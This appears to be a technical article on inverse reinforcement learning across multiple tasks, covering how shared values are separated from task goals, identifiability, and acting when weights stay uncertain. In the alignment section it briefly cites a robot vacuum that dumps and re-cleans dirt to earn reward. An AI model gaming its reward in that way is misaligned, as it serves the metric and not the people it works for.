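# Learning one set of values from demonstrations in conflicting tasks, and acting when their weights stay unsettled

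## Demonstrations, rewards and the weights between values

Multi-task inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods for inferring the values a person holds across several different tasks from records of what the person did in them. It is closely related to methods in econometrics and control theory. Someone who watches a colleague drive, cook and look after children can see the same concern for safety in all three, even though the activities have different goals and the concern sometimes gives way to them. A learning program makes this kind of inference numerically. It assumes that the person was pursuing something and searches for the numbers under which the recorded behaviour makes sense.

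Some weights can stay uncertain however many demonstrations there are. A person who has never had to trade one value against another has left little evidence of how they compare the two, but an agent acting for that person may still face that trade-off. Decision theory and moral philosophy offer methods for acting under this kind of uncertainty about what matters and how much.

### Tasks as states, actions and rewards

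The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, which describes someone making a series of decisions without full control of the results. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the machine-learning and econometric literatures, build it from five parts. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, such as a driver's current junction and the parcel on board. An *action* a is something the person can do in that state, such as turning left. The *dynamics*, written p(s′|s,a), give the probability of each next state s′ after the person takes action a in state s. The *reward* r(s,a) is a number that measures how good it is in itself to take action a in state s. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of the same reward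 now.

A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, state by state. It may name one action for each state or give each action a probability. To judge a policy, one adds up the rewards it can expect to collect from a given starting state:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s and following π

This sum is the *state value* of s under π, and an optimal policy makes it as large as possible from every state. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the corresponding sum for someone who takes action a first and acts optimally from then on:

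Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (sum over s′ of p(s′|s,a) × V(s′))

The first term is what the action is worth in itself, and the second is what it leads to. Turning into an empty side street has no immediate drawback for a driver, but the turn has a low action value if the street ends in a traffic jam.

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and a program finds a good policy by trial and error. That works well in chess, where Rawat and Rust give the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example of a harder task, because a designer would struggle to write down how to trade off the different things a driver wants.

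### Two things called a value function

In reinforcement learning, "value function" means V, the state value. Elsewhere, people who talk about learning someone's values usually mean something closer to what the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* calls a utility function that captures "what humans care about". The two are easy to confuse, but state value also depends on the dynamics and the policy. If the city closes a bridge, the state value of every junction near it changes, even though the driver still cares about the same things.

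The reward, rather than the learned policy, can therefore carry over from one task to another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and at most needs extending to new situations. In this formal setting, a person's values are the part of the reward that the person brings to every task, called the *shared reward*. The rest is the *task reward*, which is specific to the goal of one task.

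Route planning already uses a simple version of this split. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned travellers' preferences from recorded trips. Each destination makes a slightly different decision process, so they divided the reward into a learned general term and a fixed term that marks the destination. The general term covers what travellers trade off on the way, such as traffic, distance, hills and safety, and is the same for every destination.

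### From behaviour back to reward

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner receives *demonstrations*, which are records of a person's states and actions, and infers the reward that the person was pursuing. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem for control systems in 1964, and economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. In machine learning, the problem dates to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms need the person's whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. Ng and Russell intended IRL for explaining the behaviour of natural systems such as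 people and animals, and for passing an expert's skill to a machine.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people want, turned to IRL because it is so hard to state a goal correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that the purpose put into a machine had better be the one we really desire. It repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. Inferring the goal from behaviour avoids having to write it down. *What is ambitious value learning?* adds that a program that knows what people were trying to achieve could do it better than they did, which it could not do by only copying them.

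Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out two flaws in the simple plan of watching a human, learning the reward and pursuing it. The first is that a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning could come to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to obtain the human's reward for the human. The second, deeper flaw is that standard IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if alone, but a person who knows that a learner is watching may do better to slow down and teach. A delivery firm's driving logs come closer to what standard IRL assumes, since the driver is just trying to finish the deliveries.

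### Perfect choosers and noisy ones

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The strict assumption is that people choose optimally, so the chosen action always has the highest action value available. Each observed choice then gives one inequality, Q(s, chosen) ≥ Q(s, alternative), for every alternative the person passed over. The learner keeps the candidate rewards that satisfy all the inequalities. Usually a great many do, including the useless reward that is zero everywhere.

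Strict optimality also breaks easily. One wrong turn on a tired afternoon is enough to rule out the true reward. Most current methods therefore use a softer assumption, under which the person chooses better actions more often but not always:

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) ÷ (sum over all available a′ of exp(Q(s,a′)/σ))

This is the *exponential choice model*, also known as softmax, Boltzmann or multinomial logit choice. σ sets how noisy the person's choices are. If two actions differ in value by 2, the person picks the better one about 88 per cent of the time at σ = 1 and about 62 per cent at σ = 4. As σ shrinks towards zero, the model approaches strict optimality, and as σ grows, the choice becomes closer to uniformly random. Only differences between action values affect the choice, because the same amount added to every Q cancels out of the fraction.

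The formula has more than one justification, and each explains the noise differently. In the econometric version, the person always takes the best action but knows things that the observer does not. Each action's value includes a term hidden from the observer, and if those terms follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, the formula gives exactly the probabilities that the observer will find. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) also uses the formula, but Rawat and Rust read its version as treating departures from the best action as errors. The two accounts fit the data equally well for a single choice. The difference matters when an agent acts for the person, because the agent should not repeat the person's errors but should still respect reasons that the observer could not see.

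Under the exponential model, a reward that makes one observed choice improbable loses support but isn't ruled out. For each candidate reward, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices to get the probability of the whole record. It can then report the candidate that makes the record most probable. Ramachandran and Amir instead combine these probabilities with prior beliefs and keep a *credence* (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) for every candidate. This output is larger, but it preserves information about what the demonstrations left unsettled.

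### Rewards as weighted sums

A reward that could be any number in any state would leave the learner with far too much to find out. Abbeel and Ng, like many after them, take the reward to be a weighted sum of known features:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a)

Each *feature* φ measures one thing about the action and the state, such as minutes spent or danger to others, and its *weight* w sets how much one unit counts. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known case in which a learner recovered a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from flight recordings, then used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

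State value is a sum of rewards, so the same weights apply to it. The value of a policy is w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ, where μᵢ is the expected discounted total of feature i under that policy. With two features, even a complicated route can be reduced to two totals, and the weights set the rate of exchange between them. If a unit of danger counts three times as much as a minute, a driver should accept one more unit only to save at least three minutes.

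One drawback is that the rate of exchange is constant, so the fifth unit of danger counts exactly as much as the first unless the designer adds a feature that makes it count for more. Another is that the list of features has to be right. If drivers choose a road for its scenery and scenery is not on the list, the learner will attribute the choice to a listed feature or to noise. Even Barnes and colleagues' best worldwide model, which combined a neural network with separate adjustments for individual stretches of road, reproduced only 49.6 per cent of recorded car trips exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties.

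### A driver, two routes and three parcels

Suppose a delivery driver can reach the other side of town by a short route or a long one. The short route saves 10 minutes, but it runs through streets with more people on foot, which adds 4 units of risk to pedestrians. One unit is a fixed, small increase in the chance of hurting someone. The driver carries different parcels on the same roads each day, and the worth of a saved minute depends on what is in the van.

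| Parcel | Worth of a minute saved | Worth of the 10 minutes | Route the driver took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 50 | Short |
| Repair part | 3 | 30 | Long |
| Groceries | 1 | 10 | Long |

In the terms above, each parcel makes a separate *task*, that is, an environment together with a goal of its own. The state is the van at the depot with its load, and the two actions are the two routes. One choice settles the whole trip, so discounting plays no part and the action value is just the reward. Let m stand for the worth of a minute and w for the weight of one unit of risk. If the long route counts as zero, the short route is worth

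10m − 4w

The value of a minute depends on the parcel, so it is part of the task reward. The weight on risk comes from the driver and is part of the shared reward, because pedestrians don't become easier to hurt or matter less when the van is full of groceries.

Suppose a learner ignores the parcels and looks for a single worth per minute that covers every trip. On the strict assumption, 10m − 4w must be at least zero because the driver took the short route on the medicine trip, and at most zero because the driver took the long route on the grocery trip. Both hold only if 10m equals 4w exactly. The learner must then conclude that the driver is indifferent between the routes, and even a slight change to m or w alone would contradict one of the trips.

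The exponential model avoids the contradiction, but it does not explain why the driver's route varies with the parcel and treats that regular variation as noise. With one worth per minute, the short route has the same probability on every trip. The driver took it once in three trips, so the best estimate of that probability is one third. The whole record then has a probability of 4/27, or about 15 per cent, which is tolerable for three trips. But if the driver made each delivery ten times and always chose the same route for the same parcel, the best estimate would still be one third, and the probability of the full record would fall to about one in 200 million.

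The conflict disappears when the worth of a minute is set separately for each parcel, as in the table. A single weight on risk then accounts for all three choices, and the choices limit that weight to a range. This example illustrates the first of the two questions here, which is what a person's behaviour has in common across tasks and how a learner can separate that from each task's goals. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a setting of this kind, in which an agent acts for a human through a sequence of tasks. The environment and the task reward change between tasks while the human's own reward stays fixed, and the agent receives a demonstration whenever it acts less well than the human would have.

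The other question is how to act when the learner has done all this correctly and a weight is still unsettled. Suppose a minute is worth 4 for the next parcel. The driver took the short route when a minute was worth 5 and the long one when it was worth 3, so either route at 4 would be consistent with every recorded trip. The weight on risk is an *open weight*, meaning that the demonstrations narrow it only to a range and a decision depends on where in that range it lies. An agent that takes over the van still has to choose a route, so it needs a defensible way to choose without knowing the weight.

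## Why one task cannot fix the reward and what further tasks add

The driver's deliveries narrow the possible weight on pedestrian risk because each one limits it differently. If the driver always takes the better route, the grocery trip shows that a unit of risk counts for at least 2.5, and the repair trip raises that minimum to 7.5. Both trips are still consistent with a driver who would take the long route whatever was in the van. The medicine trip rules out such a driver and sets a maximum of 12.5 per unit, because the driver accepts 4 units of risk to gain 50.

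Only one number was missing there, but a learner that has to find a reward for every action in every state faces a harder problem. Very different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour in a single task, and then no number of further demonstrations of that task will tell them apart. Demonstrations of other tasks can help if those tasks differ in the right way. Most theorems on the subject assume that the whole reward stays the same across tasks and that only the environment changes, meaning where actions lead or how heavily the person discounts the future.

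### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest example is the all-zero reward, which makes every action optimal. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing it first. In a task without an end, adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices, because it adds the same sum to every state value. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also changes no choices if the person always picks the best action. Under the exponential choice model, a larger reward makes the person more consistent, so a learner can infer the reward's scale from the data, but only if it knows the noise level σ, because doubling both σ and the reward leaves every probability unchanged.

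Shifting or rescaling the reward does little harm, since an agent that maximises the altered reward behaves the same way in any task of this kind. *Potential shaping* is more troublesome, because it can be harmless in one environment and ruinous in another. It starts from any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replaces the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. One can think of Φ(s′) as a bonus for arriving in a state and Φ(s) as a fee for leaving one. Whatever a person collects on arriving, they pay back on leaving, and the discount factor makes the two amounts cancel exactly. Only the very first fee remains, and no choice can avoid it. Every action value in state s therefore falls by the same Φ(s), the differences between actions stay as they were, and both perfect and noisy choosers behave just as before.

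### A two-state example

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is in state s and can stay or go. Staying gives a reward of 1 and keeps the person in s. Going gives a reward of 0 and leads to a dead end, which the learner knows is worth 0. Staying forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the person stays.

If we now set Φ(s) to −20 and leave the potential of the dead end at 0, the reward for staying becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 3, and the reward for going becomes 0 + 0 + 20 = 20. Going gives a larger reward at first, but only once, while staying forever is worth 30. The gap between the two actions is still 10, so someone who maximised this shaped reward would behave exactly like the person in the demonstrations.

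If we then swap where the actions lead, so that "stay" ends in the dead end and "go" keeps the person in s, the person still gets 1 for "stay" and 0 for "go".

| Total from always choosing the action | True reward, "stay" | True reward, "go" | Shaped reward, "stay" | Shaped reward, "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Swapped environment | 1 | 0 | 3 | 200 |

Under the true reward, the best choice in the swapped environment is still "stay". Under the shaped reward, the best choice is "go", so an agent that followed the shaped reward would loop in s forever and never collect anything the person values.

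The trouble arises because the learner stores one number for each action in each state, and the 20 for going includes a shaping term that was right only while going led to the dead end. If the learner recomputed that term for the new destinations, behaviour would again be unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the original 1999 result on potential shaping, by Ng and others, concerns rewards that also depend on the next state, for which the shaping term is harmless in every environment.

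A demonstration in the swapped environment removes the bad candidate. For any potential Φ(s), the shaped rewards are 1 − 0.1Φ(s) for "stay" and −Φ(s) for "go". Choosing "stay" gives 1 − 0.1Φ(s) once, while choosing "go" forever gives −10Φ(s). The person's choice of "stay" is optimal only if 1 − 0.1Φ(s) ≥ −10Φ(s), which rules out every Φ(s) below about −0.10.

It does not rule out any higher value. With Φ(s) = 5, for example, the rewards are 0.5 and −5, and "stay" is still the best choice in both environments. A perfect chooser would show the learner only which action is better, but if the person is a noisy chooser, how often they pick each action is also evidence of how much better it is. In the swapped environment, the two action values differ by 0.1 under the true reward and by 5.05 when Φ(s) is 5. With σ at 1, the person would choose "stay" about 52 per cent of the time under the true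 reward and 99 per cent of the time when Φ(s) is 5.

### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much about the reward a single environment leaves undetermined. They assume that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor, σ and the exact probability with which the person takes each action in each state, as if it had watched forever. They also slightly alter the exponential model, so that the person plans with a bonus for varied choices. The bonus is σ times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the actions. The formula for the choice probabilities has the same form as before, and every action has some chance of being chosen.

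Under these assumptions, one can write down any number v(s) for each state, and there will be exactly one reward that produces the observed choices and has those numbers as its state values:

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (sum over s′ of p(s′|s,a) × v(s′))

The formula comes from working backwards from the person's choice probabilities, which give the gap between each action value and the state value as σ log π(a|s). Adding v(s) gives the action value, and subtracting the discounted value of what comes next leaves the reward for the action alone. The behaviour does not determine v. The terms containing v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so in this model all the remaining ambiguity is due to shaping.

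Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 1,000 junctions and 3 turns at each, a learner has to find 3,000 rewards. The three turn probabilities at each junction sum to 1, so the third follows from the other two, and perfect knowledge of the driver's behaviour gives only 2,000 independent facts. That leaves 1,000 numbers free, one for each junction.

### What a second environment adds

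A second environment can separate the two parts of an action value, because it changes where actions lead but not their immediate reward. Cao and colleagues write the formula above once for each environment and subtract one from the other. The unknown reward cancels, leaving one linear equation for each action in each state, and the only unknowns in these equations are the two sets of state values.

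If the environments differ enough, those equations determine the state values up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair *value-distinguishing*. The only other possibility under their theorem is that no single reward fits both records. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough. A patient person and an impatient one give different weight to the same future, so comparing their choices shows how much of an action's appeal comes from its consequences.

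Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. They arrange the dynamics of both environments in a matrix with a row for each action in each state and two columns for each state. The matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, can't exceed 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, because a constant in the reward always remains undetermined. The two environments fix the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches that maximum. The two-state example reaches it, with a rank of 3, so exact choice frequencies from the original and swapped environments would bring Φ(s) to zero.

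Environments that differ at random seem to meet the rank condition easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 sets of random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the maximum, every time. In a grid of 100 squares, it was enough for moves to go astray with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

### Values that no environment reveals

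The condition fails when part of the state changes in a way the person can't influence. Suppose a driver hates rain. A wet day makes every route worse by the same amount, and no route changes tomorrow's weather, so the dislike never affects the driving. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases no number of environments will determine the reward, even if the weather follows a different pattern in each one.

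This gap does no harm to an agent that only has to plan routes. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with a person's behaviour in the first two environments produces the right behaviour in a third if and only if watching the person in the third would not narrow the reward further. They tested this in a grid of 400 states with changing winds, where each person demonstrated under a different pattern of winds. Adding people narrowed the reward until there were four, and more people added nothing. The reward was still not fully fixed, but it produced the right behaviour under winds that the learner had never seen. The gap would matter if the agent had to choose something that affects the weather a driver meets, such as the city to work in.

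Another way to close the gap is to restrict the reward, for instance to a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts on its own. Two environments gave a rank of 552, well short of the required 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the corresponding test succeeded and the learner recovered all three weights exactly. This result depends on having the right features.

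### How different the environments have to be

A rank test gives only a yes or no answer, which can mislead when data is limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a small example with two states, only one of which pays a reward. In the first environment, the person's actions have no effect on where they end up. In the second, only one action in one state has an effect, and that effect, β, is small. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. Yet the person behaves almost at random in both environments because their choices hardly matter, so a learner could just as well conclude that they want to avoid the state they actually like. An agent with this reversed reward would do badly in a third environment where actions control the outcome.

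Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the angle between two flat surfaces in the space of all possible rewards. Each surface contains the rewards that fit one environment perfectly, and the two cross at the true reward. Limited data blurs each surface into a band. If the bands cross at a wide angle, every reward in their overlap is close to the true reward, but if they are almost parallel, the overlap also includes rewards far from it.

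Their main theorem expresses this as a guarantee. Suppose the learned reward makes both people's behaviour optimal to within a small loss ε. Then an agent that uses it in any other environment loses at most a constant times

ε ÷ sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the angle between the two environments, technically the second principal angle. (The first is always zero, because both surfaces contain the rewards that differ only by a constant.) Going from an angle of 90 degrees to one of 10 degrees makes the guarantee about 66 times weaker.

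The constant can be enormous. For the entropy bonus described above, it includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which is about 244 million with five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The theorem also assumes that the person reaches every state with some minimum probability. It is a worst-case guarantee and can't tell us how many demonstrations to collect, but the angle did have the predicted effect in tests. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from two people on a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind grew stronger, the angle widened and the learned reward worked better, both under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had been swapped with one another.

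### Why similar tasks add little

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that environments with almost the same dynamics have small angles between them. A second task that closely resembles the first is therefore weak evidence. But a reward learned in one environment is safe to use in another if even the largest angle between them is small, so the learner can best rely on what it already knows in the tasks it would learn least from.

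The driver's parcels are a small example of this. Once we know from the repair trip that the weight on risk is at least 7.5, grocery trips add no information, however many there are. If the driver also took the long route with a parcel for which a minute is worth 3.1, the minimum would rise only to 7.75.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from demonstrations in a set of environments and split the error in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the observed environments reveals. To reduce this second part, the learner needs a different kind of environment, because more data from the same ones leaves it unchanged.

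Villin and colleagues tested this on sets of ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. When all ten were equivalent, learners did equally well whether they saw demonstrations from one or all of them, and copying the person's behaviour worked about as well. As the environments became more varied, learners that had seen only one stopped improving.

They then measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. When the original ten environments were about equally different from one another, a learner that spread 100 demonstrations over them had a worst loss of 0.03. A learner with 100 demonstrations from a single environment had a worst loss of 0.18, worse than the 0.15 from copying the person's behaviour. The usual argument for learning rewards is that they carry over to new environments better than policies, but here a reward learned from one environment carried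 over worse.

Spreading demonstrations evenly helped much less when some of the ten were near-duplicates and others differed from the rest. The worst loss was then 0.20, about the same as from copying, though a learner that chose its own environments reduced it to about 0.13. This learner often picked unsolvable mazes, with every goal walled off. The person then wandered at random, which gave evidence about the reward by showing that they were indifferent between all the squares they could reach.

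### States the person never visits

The theorems about two environments assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every state. Real demonstrations cover only the states people visit, and competent people avoid many of them. A driver who never enters a street leaves no record of which way they would turn at the end of it. The learner can infer that the street is worth less than the alternatives, but not how much less, or whether the driver is avoiding the street itself or what lies beyond it.

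Less noise in the person's choices makes this worse. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A very noisy person visits many states, but their choices in each one are close to random and reveal little. A consistent person reveals clear preferences, but only in the few states they visit. No noise level gives both wide coverage and clear choices, so the learner needs another source of evidence. A change in the environment can provide it, as when the closure of a railway line forces commuters onto routes they would never otherwise take. Tran and colleagues instead pool data from many agents whose preferences have a common structure.

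Even with full coverage, Tran and colleagues need a further rule to pick one reward for each task from all those that fit. Their rule requires a chosen average of the rewards in each state to equal a value set in advance. In the two-state example, requiring the rewards for staying and going to average zero gives about 0.91 for staying and −0.91 for going. Setting the reward for going to zero instead gives 1 for staying and 0 for going, which are the true rewards. Each rule produces a single answer from the same behaviour, and nothing in the original environment shows which is right. Tran and colleagues assume that the true rewards obey the rule they use, and their guarantees for new environments depend on this assumption.

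### Choosing among the rewards that remain

If no more tasks are available, a learner can still measure how much the remaining ambiguity matters for a particular use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a way to do this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They start with the *feasible set*, which contains every reward compatible with all the evidence, so each new demonstration or comparison can only shrink it. For each of the agent's options, they find the reward in the set under which that option would lose the most. They then choose the option whose largest loss is smallest. That loss measures how uninformative the evidence is for the decision. If it is close to zero, the learner can leave the ambiguity unresolved.

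When the task is to report a single reward, this method can choose one outside the feasible set. It picks the reward whose greatest distance from any candidate is smallest, and that reward need not be a candidate itself, just as the centre of a ring isn't part of the ring.

The answer also depends on the limit the designer sets on the size of the candidate rewards. In the two-state example, suppose the learner has seen only the original environment and must act in the swapped one. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, Φ(s) can be anything from 0 to 1, and "stay" is best for every value. If rewards can lie between −20 and 20, Φ(s) can be anything from −20 to 20. Always choosing "stay" could then lose 197, and always choosing "go" could lose 199. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, and only the limit differs. Some limit is necessary, because without one the worst possible loss is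 infinite.

Averaging over the feasible set is less pessimistic, but it raises a similar problem. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method can start by giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that this favours certain behaviour before the learner has seen any, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others. They adjust the weights so that every policy is equally likely at the start, then have the agent plan with the average of the compatible rewards. This removes one bias but adds no information about the person. The average is a reasonable default when the learner has no further evidence.

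### One true reward and a known way of choosing

These theorems all assume that one true reward lies behind the demonstrations and that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Small errors in the second assumption need not be serious. Villin and colleagues show that if the learner has the wrong σ, their guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to how far the person's behaviour is from what the learner expects.

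Mistakes about patience can be harder to detect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a small test with demonstrations from two people whose discount factors the learner did not know. For every pair of discount factors the learner might guess, exactly one reward (up to a constant) perfectly explained both people's behaviour, so the learner could not use the existence of a unique fit to check its guess. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. Unknown human biases cause the same difficulty more generally, because a learner can often explain an odd choice by either an unusual reward or a mistake.

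The assumption of a single true reward is easier to check, in principle. If two people have different rewards, or one person's values change between tasks, the equations of Cao and colleagues will usually have no solution. But with limited data, the equations never hold exactly even when the reward is the same, so the learner has to decide whether a poor fit comes from noise or from a real difference in values.

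## Separating shared values from the goals of each task

A person's behaviour can fail to fit a single reward for a harmless reason, which is that the tasks have different goals. A learner that knows those goals can allow for them and look for common values in what remains. The usual way to do this is an additive model, in which the person's reward in each task is a sum:

total reward = shared reward + task reward

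The learner is given the task reward and has to infer the shared reward. The task reward includes how much the task's goal is worth compared with everything else the person cares about. That is a lot to specify in advance, but it provides a known scale for measuring the shared reward.

### The driver's weight on risk

In the delivery example, the short route has a task reward of 10m and a shared reward of −4w, where m is the worth of a minute and w is the weight on a unit of risk. A driver who always takes the better route takes the short one when w is below 2.5m and the long one when w is above it. By this rule, the three trips place w between 7.5 and 12.5. They limit w on both sides only because the driver did not take the same route every time. If the driver had always taken the short route, the trips would set only an upper limit on w, and the learner could not rule out a driver who cares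 nothing for pedestrians.

The range is narrowest when the driver takes different routes for two nearly identical parcels. If the driver had taken the short route when a minute was worth 4.1 and the long one when it was worth 3.9, w would have to lie between 9.75 and 10.25.

The same result is less certain if the driver's choices are noisy. With σ at 10 in the exponential choice model, the probability of all three recorded choices is 51 per cent if w is 10, 19 per cent if w is 5 and 25 per cent if w is 15. A learner that started with equal credence in the three weights would now favour 10 without ruling out the other two.

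### When the learner chooses the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, studies how quickly an agent can learn under the additive model. One of its examples is a self-driving car. A task reward for parallel parking is easy to write, but a car that pursues only this reward may park neatly and still block in other cars. Courtesy towards other drivers and pedestrians belongs to the shared reward, which is much harder to write down.

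In the model used by Amin and colleagues, the shared reward gives each state a number between −1 and 1. Tasks can differ in where actions lead, where the person starts and the task reward, all of which the agent knows. Amin and colleagues prove that two shared rewards produce the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. If they differ in any other way, some task reward exactly cancels the first. With that task reward, a person with the first shared reward would be indifferent between all actions, while a person with the second would have a preference in at least one environment. Adding a constant never changes the best behaviour, so the agent can set the reward of one reference state to zero and learn the rest.

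If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the shared reward by binary search. It sets up an environment in which the person, in every state, can either stay there forever or move to the reference state and stay there. The reference state is worth zero, so the person stays put if the shared reward and the task reward of the current state add up to more than zero. The agent can then change the task reward to test whether the shared reward is above or below any given number.

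Each test halves the range of possible values. After seven tasks, a range of width 2 has shrunk to about 0.016, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the true value. Having more states doesn't require more demonstrations, because one demonstration shows what the person does in every state and the agent can run a separate search in each state at the same time. To reach an accuracy of ε, the agent needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations.

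In the delivery example, the most informative next parcel would be one for which a minute is worth 4. The driver's choice of route would then show whether w is above or below 10, the middle of the range. Six parcels chosen this way would narrow the width of the range from 5 to about 0.08.

A firm usually can't invent parcels to suit a learner, and even if it could, the method would fail in some environments. If both routes had the same pedestrian risk, the learner couldn't infer anything about w from any parcel. Amin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for an agent that can choose task rewards but not the environment. The agent can find the shared reward only if the available policies differ in every direction that matters, and its accuracy gets worse as those differences shrink.

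More recent methods let the learner choose less than the whole task. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses where the demonstrator starts and finishes, so that the path between those points is informative. Villin and colleagues designed a learner that chooses among existing environments. It first cycles through all of them to get a reasonable estimate, then picks the ones that should reduce its remaining uncertainty most.

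### When the tasks come in any order

An agent that works for someone doesn't choose its tasks. In Amin and colleagues' model, it proposes a policy for each one. If the policy performs within a tolerance ε of the human's own, the human accepts it and the agent learns nothing. Otherwise, the human is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. The agent aims to cause as few surprises as possible, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

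Their algorithm treats each candidate for the shared reward as a point in a space with d dimensions, where d is the number of weights to learn. Let θ stand for such a candidate, R for the weights in the task reward, and μ for the discounted feature totals that a policy produces. The value of a policy is then (θ + R) · μ, the sum of each weight times its total. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every candidate.
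2. It takes the centre c of the ellipsoid as its guess and proposes the best policy for c + R.
3. If the human demonstrates a better policy, the agent cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre. It keeps the candidates for which (θ − c) · (μ_human − μ_agent) ≥ 0.
4. It draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half and moves on to the next task.

The cut never removes the true reward θ*. The human was surprised, so their policy must be better than the agent's by more than ε under the true reward:

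(θ* + R) · (μ_human − μ_agent) > ε

The agent chose its own policy because it was at least as good under the guess:

(c + R) · (μ_human − μ_agent) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves (θ* − c) · (μ_human − μ_agent) > ε, so the agent's cut keeps the true reward. It also keeps a small region around the true reward, because every candidate it removes differs from the truth by more than ε/2 in at least one weight.

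These two facts limit the number of surprises. Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a certain factor, but the ellipsoid can't become smaller than the region that always survives. Amin and colleagues work out that there can be at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d ÷ ε)

surprises, or O(d² log(d/ε)). With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, so the same limit holds for a thousand tasks or a billion.

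The delivery example has only one weight, w, so the ellipsoid is the range from 7.5 to 12.5, and its centre is 10. Suppose the true weight is 12, and a parcel arrives for which a minute is worth 4.4. The agent values the short route at 44 − 40 = 4 and proposes it. The driver values it at 44 − 48 = −4 and would take the long one. If the tolerance is below 4, this counts as a surprise, and the agent raises its minimum from 7.5 to 10. The driver's choice shows that w is at least 11, but the algorithm always cuts through the centre and doesn't use the rest of the evidence.

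### How many surprises are unavoidable

No agent can do well against every sequence of tasks. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary who tests one weight at a time, setting the task reward so that the answer depends on which half of the remaining range contains the weight. Any agent will guess wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range for only that weight. The expected number of surprises therefore grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). An agent that chooses its own tasks avoids the factor d because it can test all the weights at once.

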